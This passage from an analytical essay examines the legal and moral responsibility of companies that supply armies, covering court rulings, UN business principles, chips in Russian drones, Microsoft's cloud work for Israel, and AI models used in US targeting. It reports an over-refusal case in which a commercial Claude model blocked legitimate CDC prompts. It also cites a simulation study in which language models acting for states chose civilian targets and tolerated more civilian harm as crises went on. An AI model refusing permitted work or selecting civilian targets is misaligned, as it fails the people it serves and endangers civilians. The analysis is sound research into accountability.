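Sotomayor would have allowed both claims. In her view, a company that sets up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools has subjected the victims to torture. On the older statute, Jackson and Kagan joined her in accusing the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress and several administrations had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, that China had not objected to the suit, and that it concerned an American company's work in the United States. She also cited research that found only 300 suits under the statute up to 2022,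 of which 52 succeeded. Barrett replied that even a suit against an American company generally requires a court to examine what a foreign government did.

The dissent has the better argument about this suit. Judges could dismiss cases that really endangered foreign relations and still hear the others. But Barrett's position that Congress should decide who may sue is respectable, and it doesn't depend on whether Cisco behaved well.

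The ruling concerns who may sue in American courts, and the judges did not decide whether helping a government persecute people is wrong or lawful. Cisco did not dispute that international law prohibits aiding the abuses the plaintiffs listed. Barrett acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts" and suggested that politicians or international bodies might provide redress. The ruling therefore does not show that a supplier may help any government it likes.

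### Which suits are still possible

Under *Cisco*, a foreigner can no longer use the 1789 statute to sue a torturer or anyone who helped him. The table shows the remaining legal options and what they would be worth to the families if the commander in variant B served a foreign state.

| Route | Position after *Cisco* | Use to the families |
|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute, modern human rights claims | Closed against everyone | None |
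| Alien Tort Statute, the three old claims | Left alone | None |
| Torture Victim Protection Act, against the helper | Closed | None |
| Torture Victim Protection Act, against the person who kills or orders the killing | Open | Perhaps against the commander |
| Antiterrorism Act, against the helper | Open | Only for Americans, and only if the unit belongs to a listed group |
| Trafficking statute | Open | None, since it covers forced labour and trafficking |
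| State law, or foreign law in an American court | Open | Possible against a supplier |
| Courts in other countries | Unaffected | Possible against a supplier |

The fifth row applies to few armies, since few are on the American list of foreign terrorist organizations. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have been on it since 2019, so a company that sold them a targeting system could face such a suit from American victims.

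Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Batt (2026), in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, argues that it leaves almost no way to hold technology companies accountable under either statute. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) adds that companies may now pay less in settlements, through which plaintiffs under the 1789 statute obtained money more often than by winning in court. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, instead expects that the risk of litigation "migrates rather than disappears". EarthRights, a campaign group, points to recent verdicts against Chiquita and BNP Paribas.

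Both verdicts came from American juries applying foreign law. In 2024 a Florida jury found the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for killings by a paramilitary group it had paid, and awarded $38.3 million to the victims' families. In 2025 a New York jury found under Swiss law that the French bank BNP Paribas had helped Sudan's government commit atrocities by providing it with financial services, and awarded about $20.75 million to three Sudanese refugees. Banking is as ordinary a service as cloud computing, so the second verdict should worry suppliers more. The Cisco plaintiffs may take a similar route. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* discusses the argument that a federal court can still hear their case solely because foreign citizens are suing a Californian company.

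Victims have also won damages from suppliers elsewhere. In 2013 a Dutch court ordered the chemicals trader Frans van Anraat to pay €25,000 each to a group of survivors of Iraq's mustard gas attacks.

Suits over military supplies face extra obstacles in the United States. In 2007 a federal appeal court dismissed a case against Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish homes. The plaintiffs included the family of Rachel Corrie, an American activist killed by one of the bulldozers. The American government had paid for the machines, and the judges would not second-guess its foreign policy. A supplier to the American military may also have a defence under *Boyle* (1988), which protects contractors that followed reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and warned it of dangers they knew about. That defence may be weak for a general-purpose model, because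 the developer, not the government, made most of the design decisions.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, drawn up by the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie and endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in June 2011, call on every company to respect human rights, whether or not the country it works in enforces them. In armed conflicts, they call on companies to respect the laws of war as well. The principles do not depend on anyone's right to sue. What a company should do about a particular harm depends on how it is involved. The examples in the table come from the UN human rights office's 2012 guide.

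| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm through its own activities | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers because of their race | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
| It contributes to harm that someone else does | An internet company gives user data to a government that uses it to track down dissidents | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce what harm remains, and help to put the harm right |
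| It does not contribute, but a business relationship directly links the harm to its products or services | A clothing supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery to child workers | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

In variant B, the operator causes the harm, and each supplier either contributes to it or is linked to it. A company in the third row has a duty to use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the wrongdoer does. If it has too little, it should try to get more, perhaps by acting with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, weighing how severe the abuse is, how important the relationship is to its business, and whether leaving would make things worse for the people at risk. It has no duty to compensate anyone, though it may choose to.

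Under the principles, unlike in American civil law, a company can have a duty to act even if it has done nothing wrong, and it can breach that duty by doing nothing. Twitter could have done nothing about Islamic State's accounts and still won its case, but under the principles a company in its position should have been looking for ways to remove them.

### How a linked company becomes a contributor

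In 2017 the campaign group BankTrack asked the UN human rights office how the principles apply to banks. The office answered that a bank that knows a client is doing harm, and over time fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it, could be seen as helping the harm to continue, and therefore as contributing to it. Reasonable steps might include raising the matter with the client's board, persuading other banks to do the same, or making new loans depend on a solution.

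Ruggie described contributing to harm and being linked to it as two ends of a continuum. A company's place on the continuum depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts were to reduce the harm.

Suppose a company sells mapping software to an army after checking that the army has a decent record. Three months later, UN investigators report that one brigade has been using the maps to shell villages. The company is probably still only linked to the harm, but it now has a duty to use its influence. It could ask the ministry for an explanation and refuse to update the maps until the brigade loses access. Instead, it sends one polite letter, gets no reply, and carries on. Two more reports follow, and after a year it renews the contract on the same terms. It is now contributing to the harm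 on all three of Ruggie's factors, because the maps enabled the shelling, the company knew about it, and one letter was hardly a serious effort to stop it.

Under *Smith & Wesson*, the company could argue that it had treated this customer like any other and merely failed to stop. It might well win, even though under the principles it should help compensate the villagers.

The company became a contributor when it renewed, even though it sold the same maps on the same terms throughout. The renewal was a new decision, and the company made it knowing much more than when it first sold the maps. Lepora and Goodin would explain the change the same way, because they hold that knowledge raises the blame for a contribution.

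A more serious difficulty is that Ruggie's factors mix a company's contribution to the harm with its efforts to make amends. Suppose a second company designed its software around the brigade's attacks and also wrote excellent reports about human rights. Those reports should not move it back into the category of companies merely linked to the harm. It would be better to ask first how much the product helped, and to count efforts to reduce the harm only if they limited that help or were likely to. By this test, persuading the ministry to cut off the brigade counts for a lot, while publishing a policy counts for almost nothing.

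The guidance also gives no precise test of when a warning is credible or how long a company may keep trying. Under Ruggie's commentary on the principles, however, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company must see a change. With shelling, that should mean weeks rather than a year. If the company stays because it believes leaving would make things worse, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and it should accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences.

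### The principles do not bind companies

The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, and nobody can sue a company simply for breaching them. A company usually decides for itself whether it contributed to a harm or is only linked to it, and it has a financial reason to choose "linked", which does not require it to pay anyone. If the customer is an army, outsiders may also lack the facts to challenge that choice.

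The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, uses the same three grades in its guidelines for multinational companies. Governments that sign up must run an office that hears complaints. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order compensation. France went further in 2017 with a law that requires its largest companies to look for and prevent serious abuses, but the law covers only a company's own operations, subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, so it does little about abuses by customers.

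Courts can still use the principles to interpret binding laws. In 2021 a Dutch court relied partly on them when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its carbon emissions. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024, but accepted that Shell owes a duty of care to limit its emissions. If the families sued a supplier in the Netherlands, they could likewise use the principles to argue that a careful company would have acted on the warnings.

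## Chip makers and cloud hosts

Chip makers and cloud hosts are the furthest in the supply chain from a strike, and neither chooses targets. A chip maker's involvement usually ends with the sale, but a cloud host continues to serve the customer and can stop doing so. Chip makers have recently faced scrutiny over parts found in Russian weapons, and Microsoft over data that an Israeli intelligence unit stored on its servers.

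### American parts in a Russian drone

On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, over the Kyiv region. Western firms had made some of its parts only months earlier, according to a Ukrainian intelligence report described in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026). The intelligence agency listed date codes on 12 parts, seven of them from 2026, according to *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (YAC News, 2026). Timing chips with the markings of CTS, an Illinois company, were dated January to March. The drone contained at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them from American companies.

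Ukraine has an interest in embarrassing these firms, but two of them did not dispute the findings. Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, and STMicroelectronics said it no longer operated there. Neither explained how its part got into the drone.

The parts YAC News describes are timing chips, a diode and a microcontroller, not AI processors. Manufacturers sell such parts in enormous numbers through distributors. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said they usually reach Russia through "a chain of three or four intermediaries" in other countries. After that many resales, a manufacturer can seldom tell where its parts end up.

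A chip maker may also argue that Russia would get the parts from somebody else. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Russia has learned to replace Western components with Chinese ones. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the older Geran-2. In two newer jet-powered models, however, American parts still made up more than 70%. So after four years of export restrictions, the argument was largely true of the Geran-2 but not yet of the newer models. These percentages count parts, so they don't show which ones Russia would find hardest to replace.

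### The suit in Texas

In December 2025, Ukrainian victims of five Russian strikes sued Texas Instruments, Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and the distributor Mouser Electronics in a Dallas court. Mikal Watts, one of their lawyers, had spent nine days in Ukraine collecting evidence. HPPR's *Texas companies supplied technology used in Russian missile attacks on Ukraine* (2025) quotes him as saying that each drone carries the equivalent of a black box, which survives the impact and shows whose chips are inside.

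The plaintiffs allege that the companies sold to third parties they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia. They accuse the companies of poor distributor screening and wilful ignorance. In February 2026, Watts added that the federal government had told three of the companies that their practices broke export law (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*). He declined to describe the evidence.

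The companies expressed sympathy for the victims but denied liability. According to *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* (Curriden, 2026), they argued that federal export law leaves no room for claims under Texas law, that the plaintiffs had sued too late, and that nobody has a duty to protect strangers from a third party's crimes. They also said that the plaintiffs had not shown whose chips were in the weapons that hit them. Many firms' chips turn up in Russian munitions, and Russia could buy them legally until 2022. At the hearing in May, Tom Melsheimer, for Texas Instruments, said that lawful products had "somehow — we don't know how — made it into Russian weapons".

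Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation* (Curriden, 2026) reports that he rejected the argument about federal law but found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged causation. They had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries, which would not have happened without it. The judge was assessing the complaint, so he did not decide whether the companies had been careless or whether their chips were in those particular weapons.

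Better evidence from the wreckage might show whose chips were inside. The second half of the causation test, the but-for test that failed for Suzy's rock, would still be difficult. If a Chinese chip would have worked as well, the missile would have hit the hospital anyway, so a company could escape liability even though its chip was on board. That company would still be fully a cause on Chockler and Halpern's original count, but whether it was at fault depends on what it knew.

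Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* describes a similar, newer suit in New York, *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, in which Ukrainian civilians accuse a networking company of supplying equipment for Russia's battlefield communications. If Russian units relied heavily on one company's equipment, causation may be easier to show than in a case about a chip with many substitutes.

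### What a warning changes

In *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, Curriden (2026) reports that Robert Julian, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Judge Fitzwater that export law requires companies to know their customers and look for red flags. When the judge asked how a court could determine what ordinary care was, Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." The American export regulations are a little more precise, because they treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it and allow officials to infer that awareness from wilful blindness.

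A chip maker can learn from an export control that armies want a type of chip, but not which buyers will pass it on. A warning that names a distributor is much more useful. Suppose a maker sells 10 million chips a year through 100 distributors of equal size, and 20,000 of those chips end up in Russian weapons. Because that is only one chip in 500, the maker has little reason to refuse any particular distributor. Then the government tells it that two distributors handled nearly all of the 20,000. Those two buy 200,000 chips a year, so about one in ten of their chips ends up in a weapon, and the maker would lose only 2% of its sales by dropping them. If it keeps supplying them, it can no longer say that it merely sells to the public.

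The smugglers will look for a third distributor, so the maker has to keep checking. Date codes narrow the search. If a chip made in March is found in a drone in August, its maker only has to check a short list of recent sales. A recent date code also rules out that Russia bought the chip before 2022. A maker that receives a photograph of its own chip and chooses not to search its records is in much the same position as the manager who told his engineer not to count the homes.

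Financial penalties give companies little reason to check whether their products reach Russia. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted six American corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, worth $5.6 million in total, according to YAC News. In the same period, the Commerce Department fined Applied Materials $252 million over exports to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that its penalties overall had risen more than eighteenfold from 2024 to 2025. But a company that bases its checks on the size of the fines will look much harder for exports to China than for parts in the drones used against Kyiv.

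Makers of AI processors generally have less excuse than makers of diodes for not knowing where their products end up. Their best chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and need large, power-hungry data centres, so there are fewer buyers to check. Smugglers still get hold of them, and on 25 November 2026 the United States blacklisted seven companies that it accuses of diverting advanced computing chips. Makers also cannot recall a chip once it is sold, partly because of how they choose to design it. Nvidia, the leading maker, publicly rejected building in remote "kill switches" in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That objection is reasonable for a kill switch but weaker for software that only reports a chip's location.

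In the hypothetical case, the chip maker had read general news about the war. This is closer to a control on a type of chip than to a warning about a named buyer, so the maker's blame stays low. Its blame would rise sharply if it received a new order from the army along with a report from investigators about that army's strikes.

### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025, The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* alleged that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was recording millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day and storing them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The investigation, conducted with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

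According to those sources, the military's own servers could not hold a whole population's calls. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to discuss moving secret data to Azure, and the system began working in 2022. By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may belong to other units. Sources in Unit 8200 said officers had used the archive to identify bombing targets in Gaza and, when planning a strike on someone in a crowded area, to examine the calls of people nearby. Some said colleagues had used it to blackmail people or find a pretext for arresting them, while several said it had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. The Israeli military told the newspaper that it operates in accordance with international law.

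Microsoft said that it had no information about the kind of data involved and had not helped to build a surveillance system. Sariel apparently did not tell Nadella that he meant to store phone calls, and the records of the meeting refer to "sensitive workloads". But the documents suggest that Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include audio files, and that some staff in Israel, including former members of the unit, knew what the project was for. The documents also describe daily contact with the unit while engineers designed special security for its data. Both accounts could be accurate, since engineers can secure data without knowing what it contains, though daily contact gave them many chances to ask.

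In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had reviewed its work for Israel, interviewed dozens of employees, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. After the Guardian's later investigation, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

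Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company's review had so far found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith did not name the unit or say that the review had confirmed every allegation.

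Press reports went further than Smith. An Associated Press story in SecurityWeek reported that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the company had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 broke its terms of service by storing the calls. Smith's letter is also hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement in August that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data.

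Smith stressed that nobody at Microsoft had read the customer's content, and that the reviewers had used only the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. A host can therefore learn a good deal about what its customers are doing while respecting their privacy. Yet the first review missed what the second found in about six weeks. In Microsoft's defence, the first review was responding to reports about targeting and harm in Gaza, a large storage bill is not suspicious in itself, and the Guardian had sources that the company lacked. But most of the useful records must already have existed in May, so the promise not to read customers' files does not fully explain the difference between the two reviews.

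If the leaked documents are accurate, Microsoft's cooperation before August 2025 was closer than that of an ordinary host, because its engineers adapted the service to one intelligence unit. Microsoft could not easily argue, as Twitter could about Islamic State in *Taamneh*, that it had treated this customer like everyone else. After August it also had a specific warning about a named customer. If it had carried on regardless, it would have moved along the UN's scale from being linked to the harm towards contributing to it.

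In June 2026, after the review, Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its work with security agencies around the world and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Edelson (2026), in the Israeli outlet Ynet. Amnesty International points out that Microsoft still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with other products, including for military purposes. On 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning letter. The groups allege that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide and war crimes, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). They want an independent investigation of all its contracts with the Israeli government, and the full factual findings that the company promised in August 2025 to publish.

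Microsoft can hardly justify refusing the request for its findings. Outsiders cannot judge whether it did enough without knowing what it found, and it could publish its conclusions about its own conduct without revealing military secrets. The case for ending every contract is weaker, because some contracts may protect hospitals and power stations from hackers. In September, Microsoft disabled some services and left others running, so it can consider each contract separately.

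Microsoft's cut-off probably did more to inconvenience Unit 8200 than to stop its surveillance. Intelligence sources told Davies and Abraham that the unit had moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit could replace Microsoft within weeks or months. But it had to move an enormous archive, and its next host would know from the newspapers what the data probably were.

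### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry, since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract known as Project Nimbus. Google has said that the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending Israel's access, even if a government user breaks their terms of service. If that is accurate, both companies gave up the power to suspend access, which Microsoft used in September 2025.

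A host that signs such a clause has to answer for that decision, as does a developer that accepts a classified network. Neither company has said much about this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, credited Microsoft with a positive step and reported that Google had given no substantive reply to its letters and that Amazon had not acknowledged them.

### When a supplier becomes a target

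Working for an army can also expose a company to attack. Earlier in 2026 Iran struck Amazon-operated data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also provided a wide range of civilian services. SIPRI discusses these strikes in considering when companies that provide military AI become lawful targets. It adds that many firms new to the military market are encountering the laws of war for the first time.

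Most states treat the First Additional Protocol's two-part test for attacking buildings as binding on everyone. An attacker may strike a building only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that serves only banks and shops is not a lawful target, but one that also runs an army's targeting software may be, even if most of its customers are civilians. The rule of proportionality still applies, and lawyers disagree about whether civilian harm under this rule includes indirect effects, such as patients dying because a hospital lost its records. So the lawfulness of Iran's strikes depends partly on what was running in those buildings, which outsiders can hardly check.

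The United States reads the test more broadly than most countries. It also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil that pays for an army. If its enemies adopted the same reading, they could claim many more American data centres as lawful targets.

Employees of technology companies are normally civilians, and attackers may target them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a person's act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to kill or injure protected people, it must cause that harm directly, in one step, and it must be designed to help one side against the other. A technician who replaces disks in a data centre does not meet the second condition, and a munitions factory worker usually does not either. An engineer who adjusts a targeting system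 for that night's strikes might meet it. But an attack on a building that is a lawful target can still kill a technician inside.

The law protects people according to what they are doing, not how much they are to blame. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that moral liability to attack depends instead on responsibility for a wrongful threat. Attacking someone who is liable does not wrong them. On this view, a soldier defending his country against aggression is not liable, while a civilian with enough responsibility for an unjust war could be. McMahan's examples include the United Fruit Company executives who lobbied for the American-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954.

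If McMahan is right, bombing a data centre is a poor way to target the people responsible, even when the war it supports is unjust. The executives who approved the military contract are probably in Seattle, and the technicians on the night shift in Bahrain had no say in that decision. McMahan thinks that very few civilians bear enough responsibility to be liable to be killed, and that killing them seldom achieves much.

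In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009), Cécile Fabre rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that an army may attack munitions workers but not the people who feed the enemy's soldiers. Those philosophers reason that weapons serve soldiers as fighters, while food serves them as human beings. Fabre replies that soldiers need food to kill as well as to live. She thinks that liability depends on responsibility and on how significant the individual's contribution is, and that most workers, whether they make shells or rations, individually contribute too little to be liable to be killed.

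On the traditional view, cloud storage resembles food, because every large organisation needs it, while a targeting system resembles a weapon. The allegations about Unit 8200 support Fabre's doubts about that division. If the sources are right, the unit lacked server space, so plain storage may have mattered more to that project than any specialised tool.

Seth Lazar has pointed out a difficulty for theories like McMahan's. If a little responsibility makes someone liable, then millions of taxpayers and chip factory workers are liable too. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many ordinary soldiers on the unjust side are not liable, and it is hard to see how anyone could fight a just war. Fabre's requirement of a significant contribution faces the same problem, because many soldiers contribute very little. This is a good reason to keep the legal rule for staff, which does not require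 a drone pilot to estimate a technician's guilt.

Liability to attack is therefore a poor guide to a supplier's blame. A cloud host that serves a careful, law-abiding army may lose its building in a lawful strike, while a chip maker that knowingly sells to smugglers faces no such danger if its headquarters are thousands of miles from the war. But a host that runs a hospital's records and an army's targeting system in the same building is partly responsible for exposing the hospital's patients to an attack on the army. It could avoid much of that risk by housing the two separately.

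## Model developers and fine-tuners

Model developers and fine-tuners can make a wrongful strike more or less likely through their design choices, because a model's answers depend on how they train and adapt it. Makers of processors and storage servers can hardly do so, since their products work the same way whether a customer uses them for payroll or target lists.

### What a developer controls

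A developer chooses how to train a model, which requests to train it to refuse, what the usage terms forbid, and when to release a new version to replace it. How much of this control the developer keeps after release depends on how it delivers the model.

| Type of control | Developer's own servers | Classified network | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Decides everything | Decides everything before delivery | Decides everything before release |
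| Refusals | Can change them at any time | Can change them only in a new version | Anyone can remove them |
| Usage terms | Can enforce them by ending access | Relies on the customer's word | Can enforce the licence only if it discovers a breach |
| Updates | Decides when to replace the model | Offers a new version, which the customer tests first | Old copies stay in use |
| Seeing requests | Can log them | Usually sees nothing | Sees nothing |
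| Ending the service | Can do it at once | Can only decline to supply the next version | Cannot do it |

Anthropic's position with Claude illustrates the classified case. Since March 2025 the US Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats as undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the department's requests, and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage terms are a "purely contractual limit". Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had already told an appeal court in April that it had no "kill switch",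 but at that stage this was only its own account.

In September, in a separate case arising from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, appeal judges in Washington gave more weight to model updates. In reply to the argument about the kill switch, they reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

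Whichever ruling survives, both descriptions of control seem right. A developer in this position has almost no power over tonight's strike but a good deal over the model the army will use next year. Suppose it delivers a version in January, and in June credible investigators report that one unit has been striking occupied homes. The developer cannot switch off the January version. But if the ministry asks for a better one in September, supplying it is a new decision, made with knowledge of the reports. The developer is then in much the same position as the mapping company that renewed its contract after the shelling.

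Developers can also adjust what a model refuses for different customers. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. An epidemiologist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, so a refusal that suits the public can hinder a legitimate specialist. The same problem arises in war, where an officer may ask which buildings are hospitals in order to spare them or to hit them.

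### What a fine-tuner adds

The fine-tuner makes more specific choices:

- It chooses the data, such as past strikes and sensor feeds, from which the product learns what a target looks like.
- It writes the prompts, which may tell the model to return ten well-supported targets or as many as it can find.
- It designs the interface, including whether an officer can see the date of the satellite image behind an entry.
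- It usually sets the default confidence threshold for listing a target.
- It states a military purpose, in its contract and often in its advertising.

The fine-tuner also chooses which model to build on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three general models act for states in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, but Meta's Llama-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Google's Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall concludes that picking a model means picking a level of legal and moral risk. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on, with an average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A fine-tuner who tested a model only on single questions might therefore miss its worst behaviour.

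These models are now old, and Drinkall tested them without military adaptation, so the rates are weak evidence about any product in service. The point about choice still holds as long as models differ. A fine-tuner that could easily have compared its candidate models this way, but chose on price alone, has been careless whatever the result would have been.

Military customers don't always push suppliers to be careful. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armies mainly use current targeting systems to produce as many potential targets as possible. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, said in the same article that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". A fine-tuner can offer these features without being asked. Lewis thinks the most important thing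 is whether anyone checks the results afterwards. A firm that builds a targeting product could include a tool that records what each strike hit.

Such records would also help the fine-tuner justify its work. A firm that says its product spares civilians needs evidence, and the public evidence so far is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced the technology, and no evidence that AI reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the fighting may have changed as well. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until new rules exist, because imagined benefits should not outweigh harm that has already happened. Demanding evidence from suppliers is reasonable,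 but a complete halt would stop carefully developed products along with careless ones.

### Maven in Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its war against Iran in 2026, is the best-known product of this kind. Its maker, Palantir, counts as a fine-tuner here because it builds a military product around other companies' models.

American officials have confirmed some of what Maven did. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety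 of advanced AI tools". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military insists humans make the final decisions.

In 2025 Drinkall could only infer that Maven used language models. Stanley confirmed it under oath in June 2026, when he told a federal court in Mississippi that the military used a government version of xAI's Grok inside Maven. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that the model "enabled" American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) explains that the government submitted his testimony to defend gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit. The government therefore had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable.

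Officials have confirmed less about Claude. In April the appeal judges in Washington wrote that the Defense Department had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). A Pentagon official complained in court papers that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its technology's use in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the operation's morality or something else. Neither side disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

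Most of the detail about Claude comes from anonymous sources. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude in the Iran strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Journal also reported that the military had used Claude in the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. NPR repeated both reports in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) but had not confirmed either. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises Washington Post reporting that Claude ran inside Maven and that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*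 also describes Palantir's use of Claude in Maven, but The Soufan Center (2026) called this only "likely" and noted that the details of Claude's use are not public.

International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports that Iran has accused the United States of using Maven and Claude against it. Iran is a party to the war, so its accusation adds little evidence to the press reports.

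Even if all these accounts are accurate, they don't show how much any one model contributed. The Washington Post linked Claude to the first day's 1,000 targets, and Stanley credited Grok with helping to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Maven could have used both, for the same strikes or for different tasks. "Enabled" might mean that a model picked targets or that it summarised reports for someone who did.

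The same caution applies to the worst known strike of the war. On its first day, 28 February, an attack on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have told reporters that US forces carried it out, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. These accounts do not establish that Claude, Grok or any other model put the school on a target list. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the first parties to question are the operator, who supplies the intelligence, and Palantir, which decides how clearly its product warns that a record is old.

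Suppliers can find out more than the public can. Palantir works with the military on the system itself and can ask whether Maven listed the school. Anthropic and xAI are one step further removed from it. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company took its concerns about the Maduro raid to Palantir. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's product may have to learn about its use through that firm, so its contract with the fine-tuner should give it the right to ask.

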